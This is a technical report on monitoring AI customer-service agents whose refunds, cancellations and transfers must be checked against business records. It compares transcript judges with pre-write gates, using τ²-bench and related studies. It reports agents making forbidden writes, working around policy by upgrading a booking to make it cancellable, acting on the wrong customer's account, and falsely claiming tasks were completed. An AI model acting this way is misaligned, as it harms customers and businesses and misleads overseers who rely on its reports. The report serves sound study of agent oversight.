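# Monitoring AI agents whose actions must be checked against business records the monitor cannot see

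## How agents change business records, and what their monitors read

An AI agent is a language model that works on a request over several steps by calling software tools. In customer service, these tools let it look up orders, cancel bookings and refund card payments in the company's own systems. A *tool call* is a structured request to a program, with a name and arguments. A *read* is a call that only looks something up, and a *write* is a call that changes a record. The *business state* is the current content of the records (orders, balances, bookings, entitlements, earlier refunds). The *policy* is the company's written rules on which writes it allows and what must happen first.

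A *monitor* is any check on the agent's actions or replies, made before or after they take effect. Most monitors read text, but whether a refund is correct often depends on a field in a database. A monitor that cannot query the database may never see that field.

### One refund, from request to record

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay on applying programming-language methods to agents, includes a refund example, slightly adapted here. A customer writes to a shop and asks for a refund on order 4821. The agent calls `get_order_details` and receives the order. It calls `check_return_policy` and learns that the shop issues refunds only after it has received the returned item. Then it calls `issue_refund` with two arguments, order 4821 and 127 dollars. The program runs, a refund of 127 dollars is added to the database, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on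 its way.

The order's `return_status` field reads "not_shipped". The customer still has the goods.

In the original example, a monitor compares that value with the required one, "received", and blocks the call, and the agent then asks for confirmation of the return. Without the monitor, the refund goes out. The call is well formed, since the tool exists and both arguments are present, and 127 dollars may be exactly what the customer paid. According to Barke and Murali, the agent should first have established that the order exists, the item is eligible, the return has arrived, the amount is valid, and the agent has any confirmation the policy requires. Only the arrival condition fails here, but that is enough to make the unblocked refund a *forbidden write*, one that the tool carried out although the policy did not allow it.

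The agent's reply is true, since the money is on its way. This case differs from a *false success*, where the agent says a task is done but the records show it is not. A monitor that compared the reply with the refund ledger would find that they match.

### Why the forbidden refund raises no error

Every tool checks something, even if only that the order number exists. A *permissive tool* checks little more than that and carries out any well-formed write, including one the policy forbids. A *self-enforcing tool* checks the policy's conditions in its own code and returns an error if they aren't met.

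Most of the evidence about these monitors comes from simulated companies. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) took an airline and a shop from an earlier test, τ-bench, and added a telecom company. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) contrasts the airline's and the shop's cancellation tools. The airline's `cancel_reservation` may confirm that the reservation exists and then mark it cancelled, even when the fare class, the timing, the insurance or a flight already taken rules out cancellation. The shop's tool first checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid. If either check fails, it returns an error and changes nothing.

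An error stops the write and leaves a line in the record that the agent or a person can act on. The permissive tool carries out a forbidden call and returns the same success message as it does for a permitted one. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline's policy document warns the agent about this twice, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives the wording: "the API does not check these, so the agent must make sure". Compliance then depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every write.

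Real payment tools enforce some rules and not others. According to Stripe's developer documentation, *Create a refund*, the refund call raises an error if the charge has already been fully refunded or if the amount exceeds what is left on it. A second refund of 127 dollars on order 4821 would therefore fail. The first would not, wherever the goods were, because both checks concern only the charge. Only the shop's own records show where the goods are. So a builder does better to check which rules a tool enforces than to classify the whole tool as enforcing rules or not.

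### Four places to put a monitor

The monitor that is cheapest to run reads only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this kind of monitor on a simulated refund desk whose `issue_refund` pays whether or not anyone checked eligibility, "exactly as a real payments API would". The monitor was a *judge*, a language model that reads a record of the episode and returns pass or fail. Mohammadi took correct runs, introduced one fault into each, and replayed them. For four of the six kinds of fault, the reply was identical, character for character, to the reply in the correct run. A judge that reads only the request and reply gets the same input from both runs, so even a better model could not tell them apart. For example, the reply on order 4821, "your refund of 127 dollars is on its way", could equally be sent to a customer whose parcel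 arrived last week.

A monitor may read the **whole transcript**, which is the text record of an episode. It contains the messages and, where the company includes them, the tool calls and their results. What a judge can check therefore depends on what the agent looked up. If `get_order_details` returned the return status, "not_shipped" appears in the transcript before the refund, and a judge that passes the run has failed to use a fact it had. If the shop's order tool does not return that field, a gap that Barke and Murali warn about, and the customer has written "I posted it on Monday", the transcript contains only the customer's claim. A careful judge can still notice that nobody verified the return, but it cannot find out whether the parcel arrived.

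A judge can pass a bad refund because it overlooked a fact or because it never received that fact. The two failures look the same from outside but need different fixes. A stronger model or a better prompt may fix a judge that overlooked the fact, but one that never received it needs access to the records or a transcript that includes them.

**The pending call.** A *gate* is a check that runs before a write and can block it. The simplest kind reads only the tool's name and arguments, in this case `issue_refund`, 4821 and 127. It can cap refunds or reject a negative amount, but it cannot enforce the rule about returns, because neither argument contains the return status. *PolicyGuard* reports a hand count in which 29 of the 43 requirements in the simulated airline's policy need the conversation or an earlier lookup as well as the arguments.

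**The pending call plus live records.** Reddy and colleagues define a gate of this kind as a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

On order 4821, the gate fetches the return status itself, finds "not_shipped" and rejects the call. The result doesn't depend on the customer's claim about Monday or on whether the agent forgot to look something up. This works for a *state-decidable rule*, one that a program can check using the call's arguments and current records. But if a rule requires the customer to agree before a refund goes to a different card, the database may have no record of that agreement, in which case the gate can't check the rule.

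| Monitor | What it reads | When it usually runs | What it has on order 4821 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Request and final reply | After the write | A true statement that the refund went out |
| Whole transcript | Messages, tool calls, results | After the write | "not_shipped", if the agent looked it up |
| Pending call | Tool name and arguments | Before the write | An order number and an amount |
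| Pending call plus live records | The same, and the database | Before the write | "not_shipped", whatever the agent looked up |

All but the last are *text-only monitors*, which read some or all of the transcript and cannot query business state. Working systems also combine inputs. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under conversational attack, compares two checkers that both run before a write. One reads the database state and earlier lookups, does not use the dialogue, and needs no language model at run time. The other reads the dialogue and the policy text and calls a language model once for each write it checks.

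### How τ²-bench works

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024, and Barres and colleagues extended it a year later. In each task, the agent under test receives a policy document and tools that act on an invented database. A second language model plays the customer, following written instructions about who the customer is and what they want.

| | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
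|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 4 customers, 9 lines, 5 plans |
| Agent's write tools | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent's read tools | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 | 114 |

Telecom differs from the other domains because the simulated customer also has tools, 30 of them, for operating a simulated phone. The agent cannot switch off airplane mode itself, for example, so it has to talk the customer through it.

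The mix of tasks matters when testing a monitor. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides the tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must make a permitted change. Refusal is correct in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 43 of the 114 telecom tasks, but in only 7 of the 114 retail tasks used. A gate that blocked every write would therefore leave the airline's database in the correct state almost half the time.

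Scoring depends mainly on the final state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) defines *final-state scoring* as counting a task as solved if the episode ends with a database equivalent to a target, which a reference sequence of tool calls produces. The agent can reach that state by any route. For order 4821, the target would be a database without the refund, so the run would fail even if the conversation went well. Individual tasks can add other criteria, such as giving the customer a particular piece of information. Telecom tasks use only programmed tests of the end state, such as whether the customer's phone has service.

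Checking only the final state of the database is useful when an agent can legitimately reach it in several ways, but a pass does not show that the agent followed the procedure. If the parcel for order 4821 had in fact arrived and the agent had paid without checking, the database would be correct and the run would pass, even though the agent had ignored the procedure. Researchers who used the final state as their standard would then count a monitor's flag on this run as a *false alarm*, meaning a flag on a correct action.

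The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues report that human annotators who read the conversations found customer errors in 47% of airline episodes, 40% of retail episodes and 16% of telecom episodes. Errors serious enough to prevent the agent from finishing the task appeared in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. Simulated customers therefore cause some of the failures counted against agents. The tasks have needed correction too. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the 2026 version, adds banking and voice and fixes airline, retail and telecom tasks after outside audits, including one by Amazon. Scores from before and after such fixes are not directly comparable.

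### What pass^k measures

Agents are inconsistent, and the same request can go well on one run and badly on the next. The benchmark's answer is pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. A task that succeeds in 80% of runs succeeds four times running in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of attempts. (The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, asks for at least one success in k runs. For the same task and k = 4 it would be above 99%.)

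Researchers estimate pass^k from a fixed number of runs. If c of a task's n runs succeeded, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. For example, four successes in five runs give a pass^2 estimate of 6/10. With four runs and k = 4, a common setting, a task scores 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise.

Raising the average success rate to the power k does not give the benchmark's pass^k, because tasks differ in difficulty. Reddy and colleagues measured a pass^k of 29.6% for k = 1 and 8.0% for k = 5 with the small model gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 0.2%. The agent evidently handled a few tasks reliably and succeeded only occasionally on many others.

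### Why a live deployment has no answer key

A benchmark can score order 4821 because someone worked out the correct final state in advance, which no one has done for a real customer's request. Working it out would mean applying the policy to the records and the request, which is the job the company gave the agent. Repetition does not help either, because, as Reddy and colleagues observe, the deployed agent runs once and nothing in its trace shows whether that run was a good one.

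*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 detailed case studies and a survey of deployed systems. Three quarters of the case-study teams had no benchmark set of tasks with expected outputs, and relied instead on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between live versions. Programming agents could run a test suite, but most other agents had no quick automatic signal of whether their work was correct. For insurance agents, that signal came from later events such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Of the 31 systems whose teams described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% on model judges and 42% on rule-based checks. Many used both people and model judges.

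While the refund call is pending, the shop has the policy, the call and its current records. It can use these to check whether the return status on order 4821 is "received", though they may not determine how the whole episode should end.

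## How often agents make wrong changes that raise no error

Published rates of silent errors by business agents range from about 4% to 78%. Most of that spread arises because researchers count different failures and divide by different totals. All of the figures come from simulations.

### Four kinds of failure

The refund on order 4821 is a forbidden write, since the shop paid before the return arrived.

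An agent can also make a permitted change with the wrong content. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline agent that refunded $200 for a delayed flight when its instructions set the amount at $100. A monitor that checks only whether the passenger may have a refund will not catch this error.

Sometimes an agent skips a required check but the result is still correct. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *near miss*. In an example from the paper, an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a reservation they say they booked that morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking time. If the customer told the truth, the final state of the database is correct.

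*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) illustrates a false success with an airline agent that reports a "refund of $686 processed to your card" when the database has no record of a refund.

A monitor needs different information to catch each of these. It can catch the refund on order 4821 by checking the return status, the false success by checking the refund ledger, and the 200-dollar refund by checking the amount against the rule for calculating it. The only sign of the near miss is a missing lookup in the transcript, because the database is still correct.

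### Forbidden writes and wrong content

*LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a gate with formally verified rules, used a language-model judge to look for completed calls that broke the τ²-bench policies. Without a gate, the judge flagged 9.7% of episodes. The most common violations concerned authorization (572 calls). Of these calls, 338 made changes the customer had not confirmed and 268 acted on something the customer did not own (some did both).

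*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) counted attempts instead, using a gate that denied at least one call in 68 of 600 airline episodes (11%) and 131 of 1,368 retail episodes (10%). The most common reason for airline denials (42 calls) was that the reservation was not eligible for cancellation. About four fifths of the episodes with a denial still succeeded, so an agent can often recover when a gate stops it.

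Runs that pass a benchmark can also contain disputed writes. In a run that *Soteria* (2026) reproduces, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent, GPT-5.4-mini, upgraded one of them to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had already flown any of the flights. *Soteria* treats the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't allow. The benchmark gave the run full credit because the final database matched its target, so whoever wrote the target must have accepted the upgrade.

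Rules about confirmation are also open to interpretation. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, replayed recorded runs through its own rules. Its confirmation rule would have refused 5 of the 6 booking calls in passing airline runs. Most refusals of this kind occurred because the agent made a second write after only one confirmation from the customer. Any count of forbidden writes therefore depends on whether one confirmation can cover two writes.

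Wrong content is harder to count, but it can greatly reduce the chance that a task succeeds. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that each additional deviation in a write cuts the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and 96% on the retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an 80% chance of success to about 24%.

Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs of airline agents with a tool that uses language models to find specified behaviour. Besides the doubled refund, they found these errors:

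- GPT-5 entered zero paid bags for a customer who should have paid 50 dollars for an extra one.
- Claude Opus 4.1 charged 2,010 dollars to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of 1,000 dollars.
- DeepSeek-V3 booked a round trip between New York and San Francisco after stating that the return flight left from Seattle.
- o4-mini booked business class for a customer who had asked for the cheapest economy flight.

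These logs come from an agent whose prompt contained examples from the benchmark, so Kapoor and colleagues excluded its scores. The errors in the logs show what such mistakes look like, but not how often they occur. Zero is a valid number of paid bags, so a monitor can recognise the bag error only by checking how many bags the customer has and how many the ticket includes.

### Skipped checks

Rabinovich and colleagues find near misses by using a language model to generate code from the written policy that checks each write, then replaying that code on a finished run. Whenever the code needs a fact, such as the booking time, they search the earlier tool results for it. A run contains a near miss if no earlier lookup supplied the fact but the final database is still correct.

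Six models each ran 200 times on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Near misses occurred in 4.0% to 8.5% of all runs, but many runs contain no write and so cannot contain a near miss. Of the runs with at least one write, the share with a near miss ranged from 8% for Qwen2.5-72b to 17% for GPT5-chat.

The method's results depend on the quality of the search code. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced those labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex missed lookups that the agents had made, and produced rates of 17% for one agent's runs and 20% for the other's.

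*POLICYGUIDE* applies the same idea to individual writes. In passing runs where the task called for a change, an ordinary agent made 25.4% of its airline writes and 47.6% of its retail writes without a lookup that the generated checks required. These figures, too, depend on which lookups the generated code requires.

Near misses matter because customers sometimes lie. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that gives discounts to members. When a customer supplies an ID number and adds "I am a Gold member", almost all agents calculate the price without looking up the membership. The price is correct if the customer is telling the truth, but a customer who lies gets an undeserved discount.

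In October 2026, *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues) tested newer models on 656 cases in six fields, including customer service and finance. Its scoring program tracks which facts the agent has established and which record each one is about. If the agent must refund charge C2 as a duplicate, for example, looking up charge C1 does not count as checking C2, even if the amounts are the same.

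In 131 of the cases, exactly one action is correct once the agent has the evidence. In 37% to 67% of the runs where the agent acted, it did so before the evidence was complete. The figure was 39% for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code and 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. When agents waited for the evidence, nine of the ten combinations of model and software got the action right at least 93% of the time. Agents had more trouble gathering the facts than judging them. Three combinations judged at least 95% of these cases correctly when each was posed as a fixed question, but succeeded on at most 52% when they had to investigate and act.

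The strongest models were much better at not acting when no action was right. On 175 such cases, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 63% and stopped before finishing its investigation in another 35%. All other failures, including taking an action, made up about 2%. So an agent that often acts prematurely does not necessarily make forbidden writes often.

### What happens when the customer is wrong

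In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (November 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested requests that rest on a false claim. For example, a user might write "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty" when the folder's record shows one item. The researchers gave 16 such requests to 31 older models and reported averages for the 27 that reliably acted when the claim was true.

These agents were more careful when the user falsely said the folder was empty. They acted in 28% of those runs, compared with 67% when the user said nothing about it. The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5, never acted on a false claim of this kind.

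A user's claim about *other* records had the opposite effect. In this case, the user asked to cancel a reservation under a given name, and the search returned one reservation but showed a count of two. Older agents cancelled in 65% of runs, and in 78% when the user added that there was only one reservation. The newest models always opened the second reservation and then did not cancel.

The most serious errors occurred when nothing signalled a problem. Zhao and colleagues took 87 retail tasks from τ-bench and added a second customer with the same name and postcode. The shop's lookup tool returns only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 older agents changed that customer's records or used that customer's payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. This never happened when the right customer came first.

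The agent made a permitted type of change to the wrong account, and the transcript gives little sign of the error. The agent received one profile, which matched the name and postcode the customer had given. A judge reading the same transcript isn't told that a second customer exists. Changing the lookup tool so that it returned no account until the customer gave a matching street address prevented the error, and agents completed about as many tasks as when there was only one customer.

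When Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable, three agents still acted in about half of the runs. When the requester also claimed to have checked that record, the agents acted in only 6 to 10 of 43 cases. Together with the clinic example, this suggests that agents often question a claim that conflicts with their tool results but accept one that nothing they can see contradicts. Test cases for a monitor should include false claims that the agent's own lookups do not expose.

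### What the agent tells the customer

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for violations in runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. GPT-5 acted as judge, with the policy, the answer key and the full transcript. It checked six points:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether the agent described the policy correctly
- whether its claims matched its tool calls
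- whether it reported data correctly
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

A run counted as a success was a *corrupt success* if it failed on any point. Corrupt successes made up 27% of GPT-5's successes, 38% to 56% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's, and 76% to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's.

The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 95% of them. This check could find wrong flags but not violations the judge missed. Only a minority of the violations concerned writes, since actions that broke the policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. More than half of the rest were misstatements about the policy or the data, such as invented flight details. A monitor that checks only writes would therefore have far fewer violations to catch than the headline figures suggest.

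Advani instead studied runs that the benchmark had scored as failures. Of 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight model families from the public leaderboard, 1,730 failed. In 616 of these failures (36% of failures and 6.2% of all runs), the agent's closing message claimed that it had completed the task.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
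| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

The share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at 30% to 35%. Advani found that Qwen tended to infer in its written reasoning that the request must have succeeded, without checking. In telecom, the customer can inspect the phone, which may discourage false claims, but Advani warns that 15 cases from one domain cannot establish the cause.

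Some of the 616 runs labelled as false successes may be forbidden writes that the agent reported accurately. Advani's program gave a failed run this label if the closing message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" and did not admit failure. It did not check the agent's claim against the database, so a run in which the agent made a forbidden cancellation and truthfully reported it would also get the label. However, human labels agreed with the program's on 92% of a sample.

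AppWorld, a test built on personal apps such as email and payments, does not rely on wording, because its agents record success or failure in a database field. Older models recorded success in 76% of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | What counts | Counted over | Agents | Rate | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LEANGUARD* | Judge finds a completed call that breaks policy | All episodes | Agents without a gate | 9.7% | 9.7% |
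| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Gate denies at least one call | All episodes | Agents with a gate | 10–11% | 10–11% |
| *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* | Extra writes, wrong arguments or both | All airline episodes | Qwen3-235B | 54% | 54% |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | Correct result, required lookup missing | Airline runs with a write | Six models | 8–17% | 4–8.5% |
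| *POLICYGUIDE* | Write without a required lookup | Writes in passing runs | Agent without a gate | 25% airline, 48% retail | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Action before evidence is complete | Single-action runs in which the agent acted | Five models | 37–67% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Write to the wrong customer | Retail runs with a namesake listed first | 13 older models | 23–26% | 23–26% |
| Cao and colleagues | Success with a violation on any of six points | Successful runs | GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Mistral-Large-3 | 27–78% | 16–52% |
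| Advani | Failure with a claim of completion | Failed runs | Eight model families | 36% | 6.2% |

The last column gives each rate as a share of all runs in that experiment, where the published numbers allow the conversion. The converted rates vary much less, and four of them fall between 4% and 11%, although they cover different failures and models. Reddy and colleagues report that 78% of a small model's airline failures were silent, which is also a share of failures, not of runs.

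The remaining high figures have other explanations. Cao and colleagues count misstatements as well as writes. Zhao and colleagues planted a trap in every task, so their rate measures the risk of error when two customers share a name and postcode, not how often customers share them. The 54% figure counts any extra write or wrong argument, and it comes from a model that passed only 39% of its tasks.

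The rates in the table can also add up, because a near miss requires a correct final state and a false success requires a failed run, so no run can be both. A monitor meant to catch both will face more cases than either rate alone implies. Roughly one episode in ten is a reasonable first guess for agents like these, until a company has a count from its own tools and customers.

### Current scores and wrong answer keys

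Stanford AIMS's database of test results marks *tau2-bench* as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well, but recent scores are well below 100%. In Advani's data, agents passed 78% of airline and retail runs and 89% of telecom runs. In late 2026, Steel's *tau bench*, an unofficial leaderboard, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 74.7% or 76.7% on corrected airline tasks, depending on the cloud provider. The newer model's scores are no higher than the older 78% average, but the task versions differ, so this does not show a lack of progress.

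Some of the missing points come from faults in the benchmark. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in grading or specification. Its companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes answer keys that contain wrong passenger details and others that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling. When the key includes a forbidden cancellation, an agent passes by making it and fails by correctly refusing, so a gate that blocks the cancellation appears to cause the failure.

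The request to cancel two reservations, which *Soteria* used, also has a faulty answer key. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the customer also asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and correctly answered $708. The answer key required $1,628, which included the reservations the customer was cancelling, so the run was marked as failed even though the database was correct.

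Sierra's project page, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 task fixes in τ³-bench, drawing on analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. The fixes include removing incorrect expected actions and clarifying ambiguous instructions.

Audits can miss wrong behaviour that a benchmark accepted. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave two language models a procedure for finding faulty airline tasks. The procedure stops if the run passed, so it can find only correct behaviour that the benchmark rejected. Cao and colleagues found wrongly accepted behaviour by reading runs that had passed. In some, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, and the agent never carried it out. The benchmark still scored these runs as successes.

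## Which conditions can be decided from text alone

Before choosing a monitor, a builder can check where to find the fact that decides each policy clause. Some of these facts are in text the monitor already reads, but when the fact is elsewhere, no text-only monitor can judge the clause reliably, however good its model.

### Five places a deciding fact can lie

For a refund, the deciding fact may lie in:

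1. the call's arguments (is the amount above zero?)
2. the conversation (did the customer agree to the refund?)
3. a tool result already in the transcript (which card paid for the order that the agent has just opened?)
4. a record nobody has read (has the return arrived, if the shop's order tool leaves that field out?)
5. the world outside all records (does the box that came back contain the goods?)

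The same fact can appear in a tool result in one episode and remain in an unread record in the next, depending on what the agent looked up and what the monitor receives. The checker in *PolicyGuard*, for example, gets the message history with long messages cut at 1,500 characters, so it could miss a relevant field in a long customer profile.

A clause often contains several conditions, and whether text alone is enough must be judged separately for each. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment authorization for agents, includes a rule set with one approved recipient, a limit of 500 dollars per payment and a daily limit. A program can check the recipient and the per-payment limit from the payment call's arguments. To check the daily limit, it also needs the day's earlier payments, which are in a ledger.

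The simulated shop in τ²-bench allows a cancellation only if the order's status is "pending", and its policy tells the agent to check the status first. The transcript shows whether the agent checked, so a text-only monitor can enforce that requirement even when the status itself, which is stored in a record, is missing from its input. Barke and Murali propose a more general check, which requires that any belief the agent acts on be derivable from its observable history. A monitor using this check can show that the agent had no grounds for a refund, but not that the refund was wrong.

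Kang and colleagues accept a customer's messages as evidence of the customer's own choices and consent, but accept only tool results as evidence of facts and eligibility. In a retail run in *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wanted the $989.70 refund for a returned tablet to go to a Mastercard, and confirmed this when the agent asked. The shop refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The agent had opened the order, and that tool result showed payment by gift card, so the refund to the Mastercard was not allowed even though the customer had consented to it.

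Whether a field can be used to check a condition also depends on who writes it. If `issue_refund` had a `return_received` argument, the rule about returns would look checkable from the arguments alone, but the agent fills in the arguments. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, accepts an automatic check only if it reads fields the agent cannot write and its verdict changes when those fields change.

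Rhodes also gives a reason not to leave the sorting to a language model. Four models labelled rule conditions as either settled by a fixed check or in need of judgement. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On the rules of a deployed credit agent, however, all four mislabelled many of the judgement conditions (29% to 71%) as checkable by a program. Rhodes attributes this to the rules naming fields like `customer_consent_logged`, which makes them read as mechanical. These percentages come from only 24 conditions, a language model supplied the reference labels, and the four models are old. But a newer model that Rhodes added later mislabelled 92%. A person can do the sorting instead, since most company policies are short enough.

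### Twelve conditions, sorted

The refund and booking rows below mostly follow the τ²-bench policies, which Barres and colleagues print in full. The transfer rows draw on *APort Vault* and on the simulated banks in *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), and *SOPBench* (2025), which tests whether agents follow written procedures.

| Write | Condition | Where the fact lies | Can text settle it? |
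|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The customer confirmed the order and the items | Conversation | Yes |
| Refund | The money goes to the original payment method or a gift card on the profile | Order and profile records | If the agent opened both |
| Refund | The returned item has arrived | Return record | If a tool result included the status |
| Refund | The box contains the goods | World | No |
| Booking | There are at most five passengers | Arguments | Yes |
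| Booking | The agent offered travel insurance | Conversation | Yes |
| Cancellation | The customer booked within the last 24 hours | Reservation record | If the agent opened the reservation |
| Cancellation | An insured customer really is ill | World | No, it has only the customer's statement |
| Transfer | The amount is within the limit per payment | Arguments and a fixed limit | Yes |
| Transfer | The balance covers the amount | Account record | If the agent looked it up and it hasn't changed |
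| Transfer | A manager has approved this amount | Approval queue | If the agent checked the queue |
| Transfer | The customer is not acting on a scammer's instructions | World | Sometimes, from hints in the conversation |

*SOPBench* publishes a similar mapping for its own bank, showing which lookup or login, if any, is needed to check each of 20 conditions. Only three conditions need neither, and all three are limits on an amount. The payment agent in *Banking Done Right* (2025) also separates checks on the request from checks that need the bank's records. A validator checks the fields of the request, for example that the amount is not zero and the bank's name is valid. The bank's backend then checks the balance, transaction limits and anti-money-laundering rules.

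Access to the database does not help with facts about the physical world either. NRF, the American retailers' trade association, reported in October 2025 that 9% of all returns are fraudulent. Among retailers that track such incidents, 65% had seen an increase in returns of empty boxes or boxes of rocks. Once the warehouse has marked such a box "received", a gate with full access to the records will approve the refund. The remedy is to have someone open the box and log what is inside. A program can then check that entry, and the check is as reliable as the inspection.

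A scam can leave every record in order, because the bank has verified the customer and the customer has authorised the payment. The conversation may then contain the only evidence. In one of Pai and Xian's examples, a caller admits that the money in an account is someone else's payroll, and later asks for a transfer between two accounts with the same owner. The transfer would be fine without the admission, but a gate that reads only the current records would allow it either way.

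Text and records each contain facts that the other lacks. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, give the example of an agent that emails a slide deck to a group, as its user asked. The transcript looks routine, and only the group's member list shows that it includes an outside address. They tested the same model as two judges, one reading the transcript and the other querying the environment without seeing the transcript, on tasks involving files, browsers and desktop programs. Of 127 actual harms, both judges caught 66, only the environment judge caught 33, only the transcript judge caught 10, and both missed 18. In eight of the 10, the harm was that the agent obeyed an instruction, and it left the environment unchanged. Some of the 33 involved an action that was in the transcript but looked harmless there, so this count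 mixes missing facts with overlooked ones.

### How many airline rules need more than the call

*PolicyGuard* includes an audit of the simulated airline's whole policy. Its authors split the policy by hand into 43 requirements and asked of each whether a program could check it from the call's arguments, with arithmetic or a fixed table if necessary. For 14 requirements it could. The other 29, or 67%, need the conversation, an earlier lookup or both. Adding up the audit's individual labels gives this breakdown:

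| Part of the policy | Arguments suffice | Conversation | Earlier lookup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Booking | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Changing a booking | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cancelling | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Refunds and compensation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 10 | 4 |

A booking call lists passengers, flights and payments, so a program can check a good deal from the call alone. A cancellation call contains little more than a reservation number, so a program cannot check any of the five cancellation rules from it.

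A gate that reads only the database cannot check the 15 requirements in the conversation column unless the company stores things like consent as records. A monitor that reads transcripts can check the 14 requirements that need a lookup only if the agent did the lookup.

Some of the labels are debatable. The audit's most cautious count moves three requirements to the arguments column, leaving 26 of 43 that can't be checked from the call's arguments alone. Two other requirements that the audit treats as checkable from the arguments arguably aren't. One bans changing a trip's origin or destination, but a checker needs the existing reservation to notice a change. The other bans compensation for unlisted reasons, but the reason is in the conversation. Moving only those two raises the count from 29 to 31. The share of this policy that can't be checked from the call alone is therefore between 60%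 and 72%. Another company's share will depend on its rules and on how much its tools require in their arguments.

### What a missing fact costs

*PolicyGuard* also proves how much accuracy a checker loses when it sees only the pending call. The result uses these symbols:

- A is the pending call, and H is the history before it (the conversation and earlier tool results).
- Y is 1 if the policy allows the call and 0 if it does not.
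- p(H, A) is the probability that Y is 1, given both the history and the call.
- g(A) is the checker's score, a number from 0 to 1 that can depend only on the call.

The measure of error is the squared difference (Y − g)². A score of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the call is allowed and 0.81 if it is not. The theorem gives the lowest average error, or *risk*, that any such checker can reach:

lowest risk = E[p(H,A) × (1 − p(H,A))] + E[Var(p(H,A) | A)]

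E is an average, and Var(… | A) is the variance across all histories that lead to the same call. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the full history. The second is the extra risk from not seeing it. The proof has three steps, where p is short for p(H, A).

1. Take one call with one history. With probability p the call is allowed and the score costs (1 − g)². Otherwise it costs g². The average is p(1 − g)² + (1 − p)g², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (p − g)².
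2. A checker that sees the history can set g equal to p. The part (p − g)² disappears, and only p(1 − p) remains.
3. A checker that sees only the call has to give the same score after every history that leads to that call. The average of (p − g)² over those histories is smallest when g is the mean of p, and there it equals the variance of p. Averaging over all calls gives E[Var(p | A)].

The extra risk is zero only if p is the same after every history that leads to the same call. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues for judges that gather their own evidence and notes that a judge that cannot obtain a missing fact falls back on its priors. In the theorem, the best possible score is a prior of this kind, the share of identical calls that the policy allows.

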